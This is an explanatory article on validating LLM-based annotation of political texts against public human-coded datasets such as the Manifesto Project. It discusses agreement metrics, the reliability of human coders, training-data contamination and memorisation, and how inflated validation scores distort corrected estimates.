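# Validating LLM text annotation against public labelled datasets: contamination, memorisation and the burden of evidence

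## What is being validated when an LLM labels texts?

Large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are programs that generate text by predicting piece by piece what comes next. Social scientists increasingly use them for annotation, or coding, which means assigning categories or scores to texts such as speeches, news reports or party programmes so that they can be analysed as data. People used to do all of this work, which was slow and expensive. LLMs are faster and cheaper but make mistakes, so researchers who want to rely on their output need to find out how many. They usually do this by running the model on texts that people have already coded and counting how often the two sets of labels agree. If the human labels are public, however, they may have been in the model's training data, and a high score may partly reflect memorisation. Understanding why this matters requires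 knowing what the comparison measures and how good the human labels are.

### From codebook to category

Human coders work from a codebook, which defines the categories and gives rules for assigning them. An LLM can work from the same document. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give an example from a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. Their prompt (the text they feed to the model) opens with an instruction to sort news stories like an expert political scientist. It then lists 12 categories, each with a label, a short definition, notes on what belongs and what does not, and examples of both. For example, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent, but a crowd fighting the police usually goes under "violent political demonstration". The prompt ends with the news story and a reminder to answer with only the label.

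Their example story is about schoolboys who demonstrated for the release of a detained student and ended up in scuffles and gunfire with the Rangers, a paramilitary force. Mistral-7B returned the label for a violent political demonstration but, despite the reminder, added two paragraphs of explanation. A simple matching rule extracts the valid label from the start of the output and drops the rest.

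Most of that prompt is codebook, because research categories are narrower and odder than the everyday words that name them. Halterman and Keith point to two projects that record protests, one of which includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while the other explicitly excludes them. Whether such a rally counts as a protest depends on the project's definition, so a model that uses the ordinary sense of the word will label it correctly for one project and incorrectly for the other.

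### Scoring the match

The human-made labels in such a comparison are the reference labels, and the texts that carry them form the validation set. The target corpus is the set of texts the researcher wants coded, which usually have no existing labels. The researcher measures the score on the validation set to infer how well the LLM would label the target corpus.

In an invented example, a human coder and an LLM each sort the same 200 statements by whether they are about environmental protection.

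| | LLM: environment | LLM: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: environment | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Human: other | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of statements on which the two labels match, here (30 + 140) / 200 = 0.85. That is only 0.05 more than a model would score by answering "other" every time (160 / 200 = 0.80).

F1 is less easily inflated in this way. It combines precision, the share of the LLM's "environment" labels that match the human's (30 / 50 = 0.60), with recall, the share of the human's "environment" labels that the LLM also assigns (30 / 40 = 0.75). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. The model that always answers "other" finds no environmental statements, so its F1 is zero. With many categories, researchers often compute F1 for each one and take the average (macro F1), which gives rare categories as much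 weight as common ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if the human and the LLM each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. The human uses "environment" 20% of the time and the LLM 25%, so Pe = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, and κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

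Whether 0.57 is good depends on the task. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect, but these bands are the same however hard the texts are to label. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) reports a human baseline for each coding task, giving both the agreement between two human coders and the automatic labeller's agreement with them. The humans reached a kappa of 0.818 on whether a comment was relevant but only 0.477 on whether it was toxic. An automatic labeller at 0.5 would be doing poorly on the first task and about as well as a person on the second.

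These formulas do not determine which side is right when the two disagree. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis from the political scientist Kenneth Benoit's website, distinguishes stability, reproducibility and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Stability means that a coder who repeats the work gets the same result. Reproducibility means that different coders get the same result when working independently from the same instructions. Accuracy means that the result matches a standard that everyone takes to be correct. Checking an LLM against reference labels tests accuracy, and the test is only as good as the assumption that those labels are correct.

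### Training data and test data

An LLM acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when its developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, describe the raw material as "effectively the entire internet", which is imprecise but conveys the scale. The training cut-off is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. It limits what the weights can hold, but a model with web search can look up later material, and Benoit and colleagues observe that the browser versions of commercial models increasingly search while they answer.

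In ordinary machine learning, whoever trains a classifier on labelled examples sets some aside for testing. Halterman and Keith, for example, randomly split each of their datasets into 70% for training, 15% for development (trying out prompts and settings) and 15% for a final test. They left the test set alone for the whole paper so that they could not adapt their design choices to it. Separate test examples are needed because a sufficiently flexible model can get its training examples right by memorising them, and a perfect score on memorised examples is no evidence of how well the model will label new texts.

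Researchers can keep test texts out of the training data when they train the model themselves, but someone else has already trained an off-the-shelf LLM. The makers of proprietary models don't disclose their training data, and Benoit and colleagues note that the makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, typically don't either. Calling a file of labelled texts a test set therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has never trained on it.

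### The Manifesto Project

In political science, the Manifesto Project's labels come up often in this context. The project collects the programmes that parties publish before elections and codes their content. Members of its team say it is nearly 50 years old (Al-Gaddooa, Döring and colleagues (2025), in *Politik er-zählbar machen*). It has had several names, and older papers call it the Comparative Manifestos Project, or CMP.

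In *The Manifesto Corpus*, Merz, Regel and Lewandowski (2016) describe how their project codes party manifestos. It covers every party with at least one seat in parliament, or two in young democracies and very fragmented party systems, starting from 1945 or the country's first democratic election. The project hires country experts as coders, usually political scientists who are native speakers, and trains them with extensive feedback from a supervisor. The coder splits the manifesto into quasi-sentences, each making exactly one statement. A sentence may contain several quasi-sentences, but a quasi-sentence never spans more than one sentence. The coder then gives each quasi-sentence a code from a scheme of 56 categories.

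A manifesto might say, "We will clean up our rivers and build more public hospitals." The sentence makes two unrelated promises, so the coder splits it into two quasi-sentences. The promise about rivers gets code 501 (Environmental Protection), and the one about hospitals gets 504 (Welfare State Expansion). If 80 of the manifesto's 1,000 quasi-sentences get code 501, the published table shows 8.0 in the column per501 of the row for that party and election, and the promise about rivers accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that figure.

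As Attia and Chudziak (2026) stress in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, these percentages measure how much a party wrote about an issue (its salience), not where the party stands on it. They show whether a party is for or against something only where the scheme has paired categories, such as 607 and 608 for favourable and unfavourable statements about multiculturalism. Researchers most often combine the percentages into a single left–right score for each party.

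The category names can mislead. Attia and Chudziak single out 408, "Economic Goals", which the codebook reserves for general economic statements that fit no more specific category. A party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it because its proposals go into other categories.

Nearly all of this material is public, in several forms:

- The main dataset is a table of percentages by party and election. According to the Manifesto Project's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, it covers more than 1,300 parties in 67 countries. The download page for the 2019 edition, Volkens, Krause and colleagues (2019), *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)*, offers it in Stata, SPSS, CSV and Excel formats.
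- The Manifesto Corpus holds the texts themselves, many of them with a code attached to every quasi-sentence. The same Hugging Face page gives more than 1.8 million annotated statements in 38 languages, up from about 620,000 when Merz and colleagues wrote.
- The codebooks and coding instructions are there too, in successive editions. Volkens (2002), in *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, set out one of the earlier ones.

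Access to the corpus is free, but in the guide to its software package, the Manifesto Project asks users to register for an account and a key. Since 2024 the corpus has included English translations of many documents.

The difference between the table and the corpus matters when validating an LLM because a model could have trained on the table's percentages without ever training on a sentence paired with its code. Whether LLMs have memorised the codes is a separate, empirical question. Until 2009 coders worked on paper, wrote codes in the margins and reported only the totals, so for many older manifestos the public record shows what share of the text concerned the environment, for example, but not which sentences did. That probably explains most of the gap between the corpus figure and the "over three million sentences" that Benoit and colleagues say the project has labelled.

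Even the project's own files are not always consistent. Its software guide describes a flag for documents whose sentence-level codes may not match the published percentages, for example because someone recoded the manifesto after it had entered the dataset. Another field records which edition of the coding instructions the coder used. A validator who takes human labels from the corpus is therefore choosing one version of the human coding, perhaps without noticing.

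### How reliable are the human codes?

The best-known evidence suggests that human codings of party manifestos are not very reliable. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) point out that nearly every manifesto is coded only once, by one coder, so the data normally contain no second coding from which to estimate error. They asked trained coders to code sample manifestos supplied by the Manifesto Project, then compared the results with each other and with the project's published codes. The agreement coefficients usually quoted from the experiment lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.5. Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem", traced its effect on the left–right scale, and recommended a much simpler set of categories.

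Merz and colleagues, who are on the project's staff, are more positive. They credit the coder training with a consistent understanding of the categories across countries and an acceptable level of reliability. Training may well have improved, and most of the statements in today's corpus were added after the 2012 experiment, so it is not direct evidence of how reliably they were coded. But nobody has repeated the coding on a large scale. Benoit and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2012 study, wrote in 2025 that the profession has "no sense" of how reproducible the dataset is, because it costs too much to redo.

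Noisy reference labels limit how often a flawless LLM can match them, but that limit can be higher than the agreement between human coders. If every statement has one right code and human coders find it 70% of the time, with their errors scattered independently over dozens of categories, two coders will both be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of statements. They will rarely agree on the rest, so their overall agreement will be about one half. A flawless LLM would match either coder 70% of the time. Exceeding the agreement between humans is therefore not suspicious in itself, but a score of 85% would be, because the LLM would have to match the coder's mistakes on at least 15 of every 100 statements.

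A model can reproduce a coder's errors without having seen the coder's labels. Some sentences mislead people and models alike, and others have more than one reasonable code. A promise to subsidise solar panels, for example, could reasonably go under environment, technology or business incentives. Still, the more closely a model's labels match one fallible coder's, the less of that match can be explained by correct coding.

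### Why validators use them anyway

The alternative is to pay for new labels. Benoit and colleagues estimate that the Manifesto Project and the similar Comparative Policy Agendas Project each spent decades and millions of dollars on labelling, with hundreds of trained annotators. A researcher testing an LLM can use the existing labels for free, in dozens of languages and in quantities no single study could afford. Reviewers are also unlikely to object to such a widely used benchmark. By April 2025 the Manifesto Project's website listed 785 peer-reviewed publications that used its data, not counting those by its core team.

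Benoit and colleagues say openly that they chose party positions as a test case because authoritative datasets already existed for the quantities they wanted to estimate. They had LLMs score 235 manifestos in 21 languages on six policy issues and compared the scores with published expert surveys and with scales built from the Manifesto Project's codes. They then scored 23 coalition agreements, the policy deals that parties strike when they form a government together, on which far less research exists. They could check these scores against a prediction from coalition theory that an agreed position should fall between those of the member parties. That is a much looser test than a comparison with expert ratings, so a good part of the confidence in the scores for the agreements has to come from the results on the manifestos.

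## Why can a high score on public labels mislead?

Good results on manifestos are a reason to trust an LLM on coalition agreements only if it labels both in the same way. It may label them differently when the manifesto labels are public. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) explains why. The explanation appeared in a preprint in February 2024 and, almost word for word, in the journal *Sociologica* later that year.

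### Törnberg's argument

Törnberg argues that the rule that test data must stay out of the training data doesn't quite apply to LLM annotation. Applied strictly, the rule would make LLMs impossible to validate, because their training data are so vast that a researcher has to assume they include almost any public text. The researcher wants to know how well the model will code a particular target corpus. If the model trained on both that corpus and the validation texts, the score is still informative because the two are comparable. Exposure can even be desirable, since coding often takes background knowledge. For example, to infer a user's ideology from a social media post, a coder may have to know which policies each party was defending at the time.

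A model's accuracy may vary across a dataset if it trained on only part of the material. Suppose a researcher uses a model with a 2024 training cut-off to code parliamentary speeches from 2015 to 2026. The coding may get worse for the later speeches, and the researcher could mistake that for a change in how politicians talk. Törnberg therefore recommends validating the earlier and later parts separately.

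Törnberg says researchers should avoid validating on public databases such as the Manifesto Project's. The LLM has probably trained on the database and "may simply be reproducing the labels", so it may not perform as well on texts without public labels. Törnberg thinks people often overstate this risk, because a model that learns to predict the next word across a massive training set may well not have memorised the columns of a CSV file (a table stored as plain text). But it is up to the validator to show this.

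### Text exposure and label exposure

Text exposure means that the model trained on the texts but not on their labels, and it can affect the validation set and the target corpus equally. Label exposure means that the model trained on the texts together with their labels. It can affect only the validation set, because the target corpus has no labels yet. A model can therefore score well by reproducing labels from its training data, but it can't do this on the target corpus, so such a score doesn't show how well it will label new texts.

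In computer science, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) had already distinguished contamination with inputs alone from contamination with both inputs and labels, and rejected any test set whose labels are in the training corpus. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) call exposure to the evaluation labels the most harmful kind of contamination and say it completely invalidates the experiment. They also warn about exposure to the annotation guidelines, but this matters less for text annotation because the researcher usually puts the codebook in the prompt anyway.

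| The model trained on | Can the same hold for the target corpus? | Does the score carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The codebook | Yes, if the researcher uses the same codebook | Yes |
| The validation texts | Yes, if the target corpus is public and predates the training cut-off | Yes, if exposure is about equal |
| The validation texts with their labels | No, because nobody has published labels for it | Not reliably |

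Equal exposure is hard to check, and unequal exposure to the texts may inflate scores somewhat even without the labels. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch. Adding the unlabelled texts of a sentiment test to the training data raised accuracy on the test from about 48% to 55%. These tiny models performed near chance, so the result is only a caution. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports virtually no inflation for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The training data did overlap with those tests, but probably only with their source texts.

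If the task is to label what a text states, a label that the model supplies from background knowledge can also be wrong for the task, even when it is factually correct. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found that one of three commercial models filled in the occupations, ages and countries of famous people when the text gave none of them.

The point about CSV files is more or less reassuring depending on what the file contains. Memorising the Manifesto Project's table of percentages wouldn't help a model label individual sentences. Similarly, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that training on a test's outputs without its texts had little effect, though it calls for more work before anyone dismisses the risk. But if a researcher uses an LLM to score whole manifestos, those percentages, or the left–right scores computed from them, are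 the reference labels. A file from the Manifesto Corpus can also put each quasi-sentence right next to its code, so a model learning to predict what comes next in the file is trained to predict the label from the text.

### How much recall could add to a score

Suppose that the model recalls the labels of a share m of the validation set and codes the remaining texts with accuracy a. If the recalled labels always match the reference labels, the observed accuracy is

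S = m + (1 − m)a.

If a model recalls the correct labels for half the texts in a public dataset (m = 0.5) and gets 60% of the rest right (a = 0.6), its score is S = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. On new texts, where it has no labels to recall, it would get only 60% right.

The inflation is S − a = m(1 − a), so recall adds most to the score of a model that codes badly. If a were 0.9, recalling half the labels would raise the score only to 0.95. Recall can therefore reverse the ranking of two models. A model that codes with accuracy 0.75 and recalls nothing would rank below the model in the example, which scores 0.8, so a researcher choosing by score would pick the less accurate coder.

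Solving for a gives a = (S − m) / (1 − m). The researcher observes S but neither m nor a, and a score of 0.8 is compatible with very different models:

| Share of labels recalled (m) | Accuracy on new texts (a) if S = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |

The formula assumes that recall is always right, but a model could recall the label of a similar sentence or a label from an older version of the dataset. If recalled labels match the reference labels with probability c, the score is mc + (1 − m)a. With c = 0.9, the score in the example is 0.75 instead of 0.8. If c is lower than a, the score is lower than it would be without recall.

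A model can match a reference label that is wrong. Suppose a coder is right 70% of the time, and a model has memorised half of that coder's labels and labels the rest correctly. The model would match 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% of the coder's labels, including the mistakes it memorised.

Another assumption is that recall is unrelated to difficulty. If half the texts in a validation set are easy (the model codes them with accuracy 0.9) and half are hard (0.3), the average is still 0.6. If the model recalls the labels of the easy half, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, because it would have coded most of those texts correctly anyway. If it recalls the labels of the hard half, it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. In both cases m is 0.5 and accuracy on similar new texts is 0.6. The score exceeds that accuracy by the share of texts whose labels the model recalls and would otherwise have got wrong.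 It isn't obvious which case is more realistic. Stock phrases that turn up in many manifestos are probably easy both to memorise and to code, but an unusual sentence could be easy to memorise and hard to code.

A memorised label affects the score only if the model uses it, so *Data Contamination* (2022) measures memorisation and exploitation separately. Its experiments add a random half of a test set, with labels, to the training data and leave the other half out. A higher score on the included half indicates that the model is exploiting the labels. In the formula, m must therefore be the share of labels that the model both recalls and uses, which may be well below the share it has memorised.

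A high score on public labels doesn't prove that a model has memorised them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 LLMs code the same texts from the same codebooks. The models are very unlikely to have trained on the human labels, which were produced for this study. The recent models still agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. So a model that scores 0.8 on the Manifesto Project's labels may simply be good at coding texts.

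### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) formally analyse the problem for economists in *Large Language Models*, where they call it training leakage. They treat prediction and measurement (which they call estimation) separately.

In a prediction problem, the researcher uses a text to predict something outside it, such as whether a bill will pass, given its description. The researcher runs the model on a sample and wants to know how well it would do across some wider population of texts. Call a text's status whether or not it was in the training data. The leakage term is then the expected sum, over the texts in the sample, of

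[P(status | sampled) / P(status) − 1] × loss,

where the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. Ludwig and colleagues prove that the result on the sample generalises if and only if this term is zero. It is zero when learning that the researcher sampled a text reveals nothing about whether the model trained on it.

Suppose the model trained on half the texts in the population, and it gets 10% of those wrong and 40% of the others. Its error rate for the population is 25%, and a random sample will show roughly that. But if 80% of the researcher's sample comes from the training data, the observed error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The ratio in the formula is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for texts in the training data and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the others, so the sample gives too much weight to the texts the model labels more accurately.

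Ludwig and colleagues sometimes describe the condition as no overlap between the training data and the sample. The formal version is weaker, because it allows overlap as long as the sample has no more of it than the population. Törnberg describes the same condition informally, in terms of text exposure. A researcher can meet the formal version by drawing a random sample from a well-defined corpus, or by using documents that the model cannot have trained on, such as confidential files or texts that appeared after the developers published the model's weights.

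Their evidence of leakage comes from 10,000 bills in the US Congress. Given the first half of each bill's description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them exactly, and telling it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction date only reduced that to 330. They also attribute its 91.2% accuracy in predicting which bills passed the House to leakage. That is less convincing, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so answering "no" every time would have been right 92.6% of the time. The exact completions are much better evidence of leakage, and they suggest that GPT-4o had already seen the text of those descriptions.

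In a measurement problem, the researcher wants labels for something in the text, such as a bill's policy area, to relate it to something else, such as the sponsor's party. Ludwig and colleagues divide the gap between the result from the LLM's labels and the result from ideal labels into two terms, one for coding errors and one for leakage. The leakage term is zero if the researcher codes the whole target corpus or a random sample of it, so Ludwig and colleagues concentrate on coding errors. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) summarises their rule for measurement as no overlap between the training data and the texts under study, which is stricter than their framework requires.

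A prediction is informative only if the model didn't already have the outcome, but a measurement only has to be correct. Even if a model had memorised the correct policy area of every bill in the target corpus, the researcher could still use its labels.

Validation reintroduces leakage. A researcher who scores an LLM on public labels and applies the result to another corpus is using texts that have public labels to predict how the model will do on texts that don't. Drawing the validation set at random from the Manifesto Corpus doesn't solve this, because the score would be a fair estimate only of performance on that corpus, including on texts whose labels the model has memorised, and the researcher wants to know about a different corpus.

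### What inflated scores do to research findings

Researchers usually use labels to calculate something else, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that even experienced researchers underestimate how much coding errors affect those calculations. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them, but the correction will be wrong if those rates come from a contaminated validation set.

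For example, an LLM might annotate a corpus of 10,000 speeches, 10% of which belong to some category. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.70, meaning that it flags 70% of the speeches that belong. (Sensitivity is the same as recall in the F1 formula, but in this section "recall" refers to memory.) Suppose also that its specificity is 0.90, meaning that it leaves 90% of the other speeches unflagged, so its false positive rate is 10%. The LLM then flags 1,600 speeches, or 16% of the corpus, 700 of them correctly and 900 incorrectly.

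The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe its use at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

With the real error rates, this gives (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is correct. Suppose instead that the researcher validated the LLM on public labels it had partly memorised, and found a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The correction then gives (0.16 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.149, or about 15%. This removes only about one of the six percentage points of error, but the result looks reliable because the raw and corrected figures are so close. The researcher would also believe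 that about 16% of the flagged speeches are mistakes, when the real figure is 56%.

Rates that high correspond to recalling roughly 70% of the labels, which is a lot. Applying the recall formula to sensitivity and specificity separately shows how the damage grows with the share recalled:

| Share of labels recalled | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|---|
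| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 13.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 14.8% |

Labelling errors also distort comparisons. If the true share doubles from 10% to 20%, the flagged share rises only from 16% to 22%. Correcting with the real sensitivity and specificity recovers the ten-point increase. Correcting with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 gives a rise of only about seven points, from 14.9% to 21.8%.

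Specificity matters most for rare categories. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items wrong. The Manifesto Project's categories aren't usually that rare, but there are 56 of them, so the average one accounts for less than 2% of a manifesto. Overstating specificity even slightly can therefore badly distort an estimate.

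In a regression, the pattern of the LLM's errors matters as well as their number. Ludwig and colleagues show that when the LLM's label is the dependent variable, the bias equals the coefficients from regressing the LLM's errors on the explanatory variables. For example, if the model tends to miscode the texts of new parties, a comparison of new and old parties will be biased. A validation set whose labels the model has memorised could hide that tendency completely.

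### Correcting errors with a sample of human labels

Other correction methods don't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. They work directly with the gap between the human labels and the LLM's. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call theirs design-based supervised learning (DSL). The LLM labels every document in the target corpus and experts label a sample of them. DSL then computes a corrected label for each document:

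Ỹ = g + (R / π)(Y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the LLM's label and any other information about the document. Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher selected the document for expert labelling. If no expert has labelled the document, the corrected label is g. If an expert has, the error Y − g is multiplied by 1/π and added to g, so that it also represents the errors in documents that no expert labelled. When a researcher randomly picks 100 documents out of 10,000, π is 0.01 and each error is multiplied by 100. The corrected labels then replace the LLM's in the analysis.

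Egami and colleagues prove that this works in large samples, no matter how biased the LLM is. They also show that even accurate labels need correcting. In a simulation where the automatic labels were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals based on the uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The guarantee depends on the researcher knowing π, the probability that a document is selected for labelling, and on π being above zero for every document in the target corpus. Public labels from another corpus don't meet this requirement. If the target corpus consists of coalition agreements and the labels come from manifestos, no coalition agreement had any chance of selection. Even without contamination, the LLM's errors might differ between the two kinds of document. Exposure to the public labels adds a difference in a known direction, because it makes the LLM's errors smaller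 on the manifestos, where the researcher measures them.

In the prevalence example, suppose that 10% of the texts in the public validation set also belong to the category. The LLM, with its apparent sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.97, flags 11.7% of them, 1.7 points more than the human coders. Subtracting 1.7 points from the 16% it flags in the target corpus leaves 14.3%, still far from 10%. The estimate also looks more precise than it should, because these methods produce narrower confidence intervals when the LLM's errors on the labelled documents are small.

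New expert labels for a random sample of the target corpus avoid the problem. The model's exposure to the text is then the same, on average, for the documents the experts read and those they didn't, and the model can't have trained on the new labels because they didn't exist at the time. In simulations by Ludwig and colleagues, labelling 250 of 5,000 bills removed nearly all the bias, and labelling 125 worked about as well. Combining the human labels with the LLM's also gave more precise estimates than using the human labels alone.

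That gain in precision may be overstated. The human labels in the simulations came from the Congressional Bills Project, a public dataset that Egami and colleagues also used. If the LLMs had memorised some of these labels, the correction would still have worked, because the simulated validation samples were drawn at random from the same pool and the LLMs' errors would have been equally small inside and outside them. But the LLMs would have appeared to add more precision than they would for a corpus that nobody has coded.

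Other studies disagree about how much the LLM contributes. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) finds that DSL and a similar method, prediction-powered inference, on average came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) finds that correction methods such as DSL reduced false findings but raised the risk of missing real effects, by up to 60 percentage points compared with naively pooling human and LLM labels. A moderate random sample of human labels alone balanced these two risks better.

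Small samples also contain few of the errors that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which 13% of postings belong to the category of interest and the LLM misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on them.

A public dataset may have more than a million labels, but extra labels reduce only random error. In the prevalence example, the estimated share would still be 14.3% with a larger set of memorised labels, but the confidence interval would be narrower.

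## Have LLMs memorised the Manifesto Project's codes?

A model's score on the Manifesto Project's labels overstates its coding ability by an amount that depends mainly on how many of those labels it recalls and uses. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of such recall for the sentence-level codes. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that models have not memorised the codes on a large scale, but much of it comes from small or older models.

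### What a model could have trained on

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, sort contamination into four levels and explain them by comparing the model to a student before an exam. At the semantic level, the student has seen the questions in different words. At the information level, the student has heard something about the exam, such as which answer is most often correct. At the data level the student has the actual questions, and at the label level the answers as well. For a researcher who validates an LLM on sentence-level codes, the material sorts as follows:

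| Material | Level | Where it is public |
|---|---|---|
| News and other writing about the parties | Semantic | All over the web |
| The codebook, and papers describing the dataset | Information | Web pages and PDFs |
| Party-level percentages | Information | Tables anyone can download |
| The manifestos | Data | Party websites, archives, the Manifesto Corpus |
| Quasi-sentences with their codes | Label | The Manifesto Corpus, after free registration; copies and examples elsewhere |

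The percentages belong to the information level because they give the distribution of the labels. A model that recalled that 30% of a manifesto was about welfare could guess "welfare" more often without recalling the code of any sentence. (If the researcher scores whole manifestos instead, the percentages are the labels.)

Xu and colleagues also class exposure to a benchmark's training examples as information-level contamination. The Manifesto Corpus has no fixed test set, so a coded sentence seen in training counts as a leaked label if the researcher samples it for testing, and as information if not. A model trained on coded sentences outside the sample may simply have become better at applying the scheme. That is real coding ability, at least for manifestos, though it may help less with speeches or coalition agreements.

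A model doesn't necessarily memorise the text it is trained on. It is more likely to memorise a passage that occurs often in its training data, and larger models memorise more. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found this effect of size in models that write computer programs. It also points out that a model may have memorised more of its training text than researchers can get it to reproduce.

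By that standard, the manifestos themselves are good candidates for memorisation, because parties publish them, archives copy them and journalists quote the best-known lines. The codebook is probably a good candidate too.

Repetition also makes the table of percentages easier to memorise, because each new edition carries over the rows for past elections. *Large Language Model Hacking* links directly to the 2024 edition's CSV file, and a crawler (a program that collects web pages for training data) could have followed such a link. But the format makes memorised rows hard to use, because each row is a long string of decimals and the column names appear only once, at the top of the file. To recall how much the British Labour Party wrote about the environment in 1997, a model would have to reproduce the right row and then find the right column in it.

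The sentence-level files put each code right next to its text, but crawlers don't normally register for access keys, and most of the 1.8 million coded statements probably appear with their codes in very few places.

Papers reveal some of the codes by printing a few coded sentences as examples. *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions* (Caliskan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) prints a Democratic promise to restore non-discrimination protections in health insurance next to the human coder's category, "Equality: Positive". *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) shows a manifesto statement that the project had coded as market regulation. Memorising a handful of such examples would barely change a model's score on thousands of statements.

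### Can models reproduce the party-level figures?

Attia and Chudziak asked models about parties without giving them any manifesto text. They chose the four largest and most internationally recognisable parties from each of two elections, Japan's in 2021 and South Korea's in 2020, and ten of the Manifesto Project's categories. They then turned the published percentages into four levels of emphasis:

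- below 1%: not a stated priority
- 1% to 5%: minor emphasis
- 5% to 10%: moderate emphasis
- above 10%: major emphasis or core priority

Seven models (Cohere Command-A, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Mistral Large, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) each answered 100 questions. In 80 of them, the model had to place one named party on the four-level scale for one issue. In the other 20, it had to say which of a country's four parties put the most emphasis on an issue and which the least. The models had no web search and were told to admit when they weren't confident. Attia and Chudziak left the misleading category "Economic Goals" out of the main results, which therefore cover nine issues.

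| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the right level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models did worse at placement than a program that answers "not a stated priority" every time. Refusals explain only part of this. The models answered "don't know" 13.8% of the time and got 26% of the remaining questions right. Claude Sonnet declined an unusually high 39 of its 72 questions and got 15 of the other 33 right (45%). It may have answered mainly when it could judge the level, but 33 answers are too few to tell.

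The 22.2% baseline makes the models' success at ordering look more impressive than it is. It comes from naming the same party every time, which is bound to be wrong for one of the two countries. That party came top in 4 of the 18 combinations of country and issue. In the other country, with nine issues and four parties, some party must have come top at least three times, so picking one fixed party per country would score roughly 39% to 44%. The models still beat that, but by much less than the factor of 2.6 that Attia and Chudziak report.

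On the six issues where the parties really differed, the models named the top party 69.6% of the time. On the other three, all the parties gave each issue the same level of emphasis (they all stressed welfare and barely mentioned the other two), and the models' results could be explained by chance.

Attia and Chudziak's explanation is that a model can learn the order from ordinary prose without learning the numbers, because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but rarely write down what percentage of a manifesto is about welfare. The models tended to overstate an issue's priority, which fits this explanation. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the coded figure was that high in only 33.7% of cases. Yet the order implied by a model's incorrect levels was about as accurate as the order it gave when asked directly.

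This is decent evidence that these models don't draw on the Manifesto Project's table when asked about a party. If they did, they would have placed parties correctly far more often. Even if every correct placement came from memory, that would be only 22.4% of the answers.

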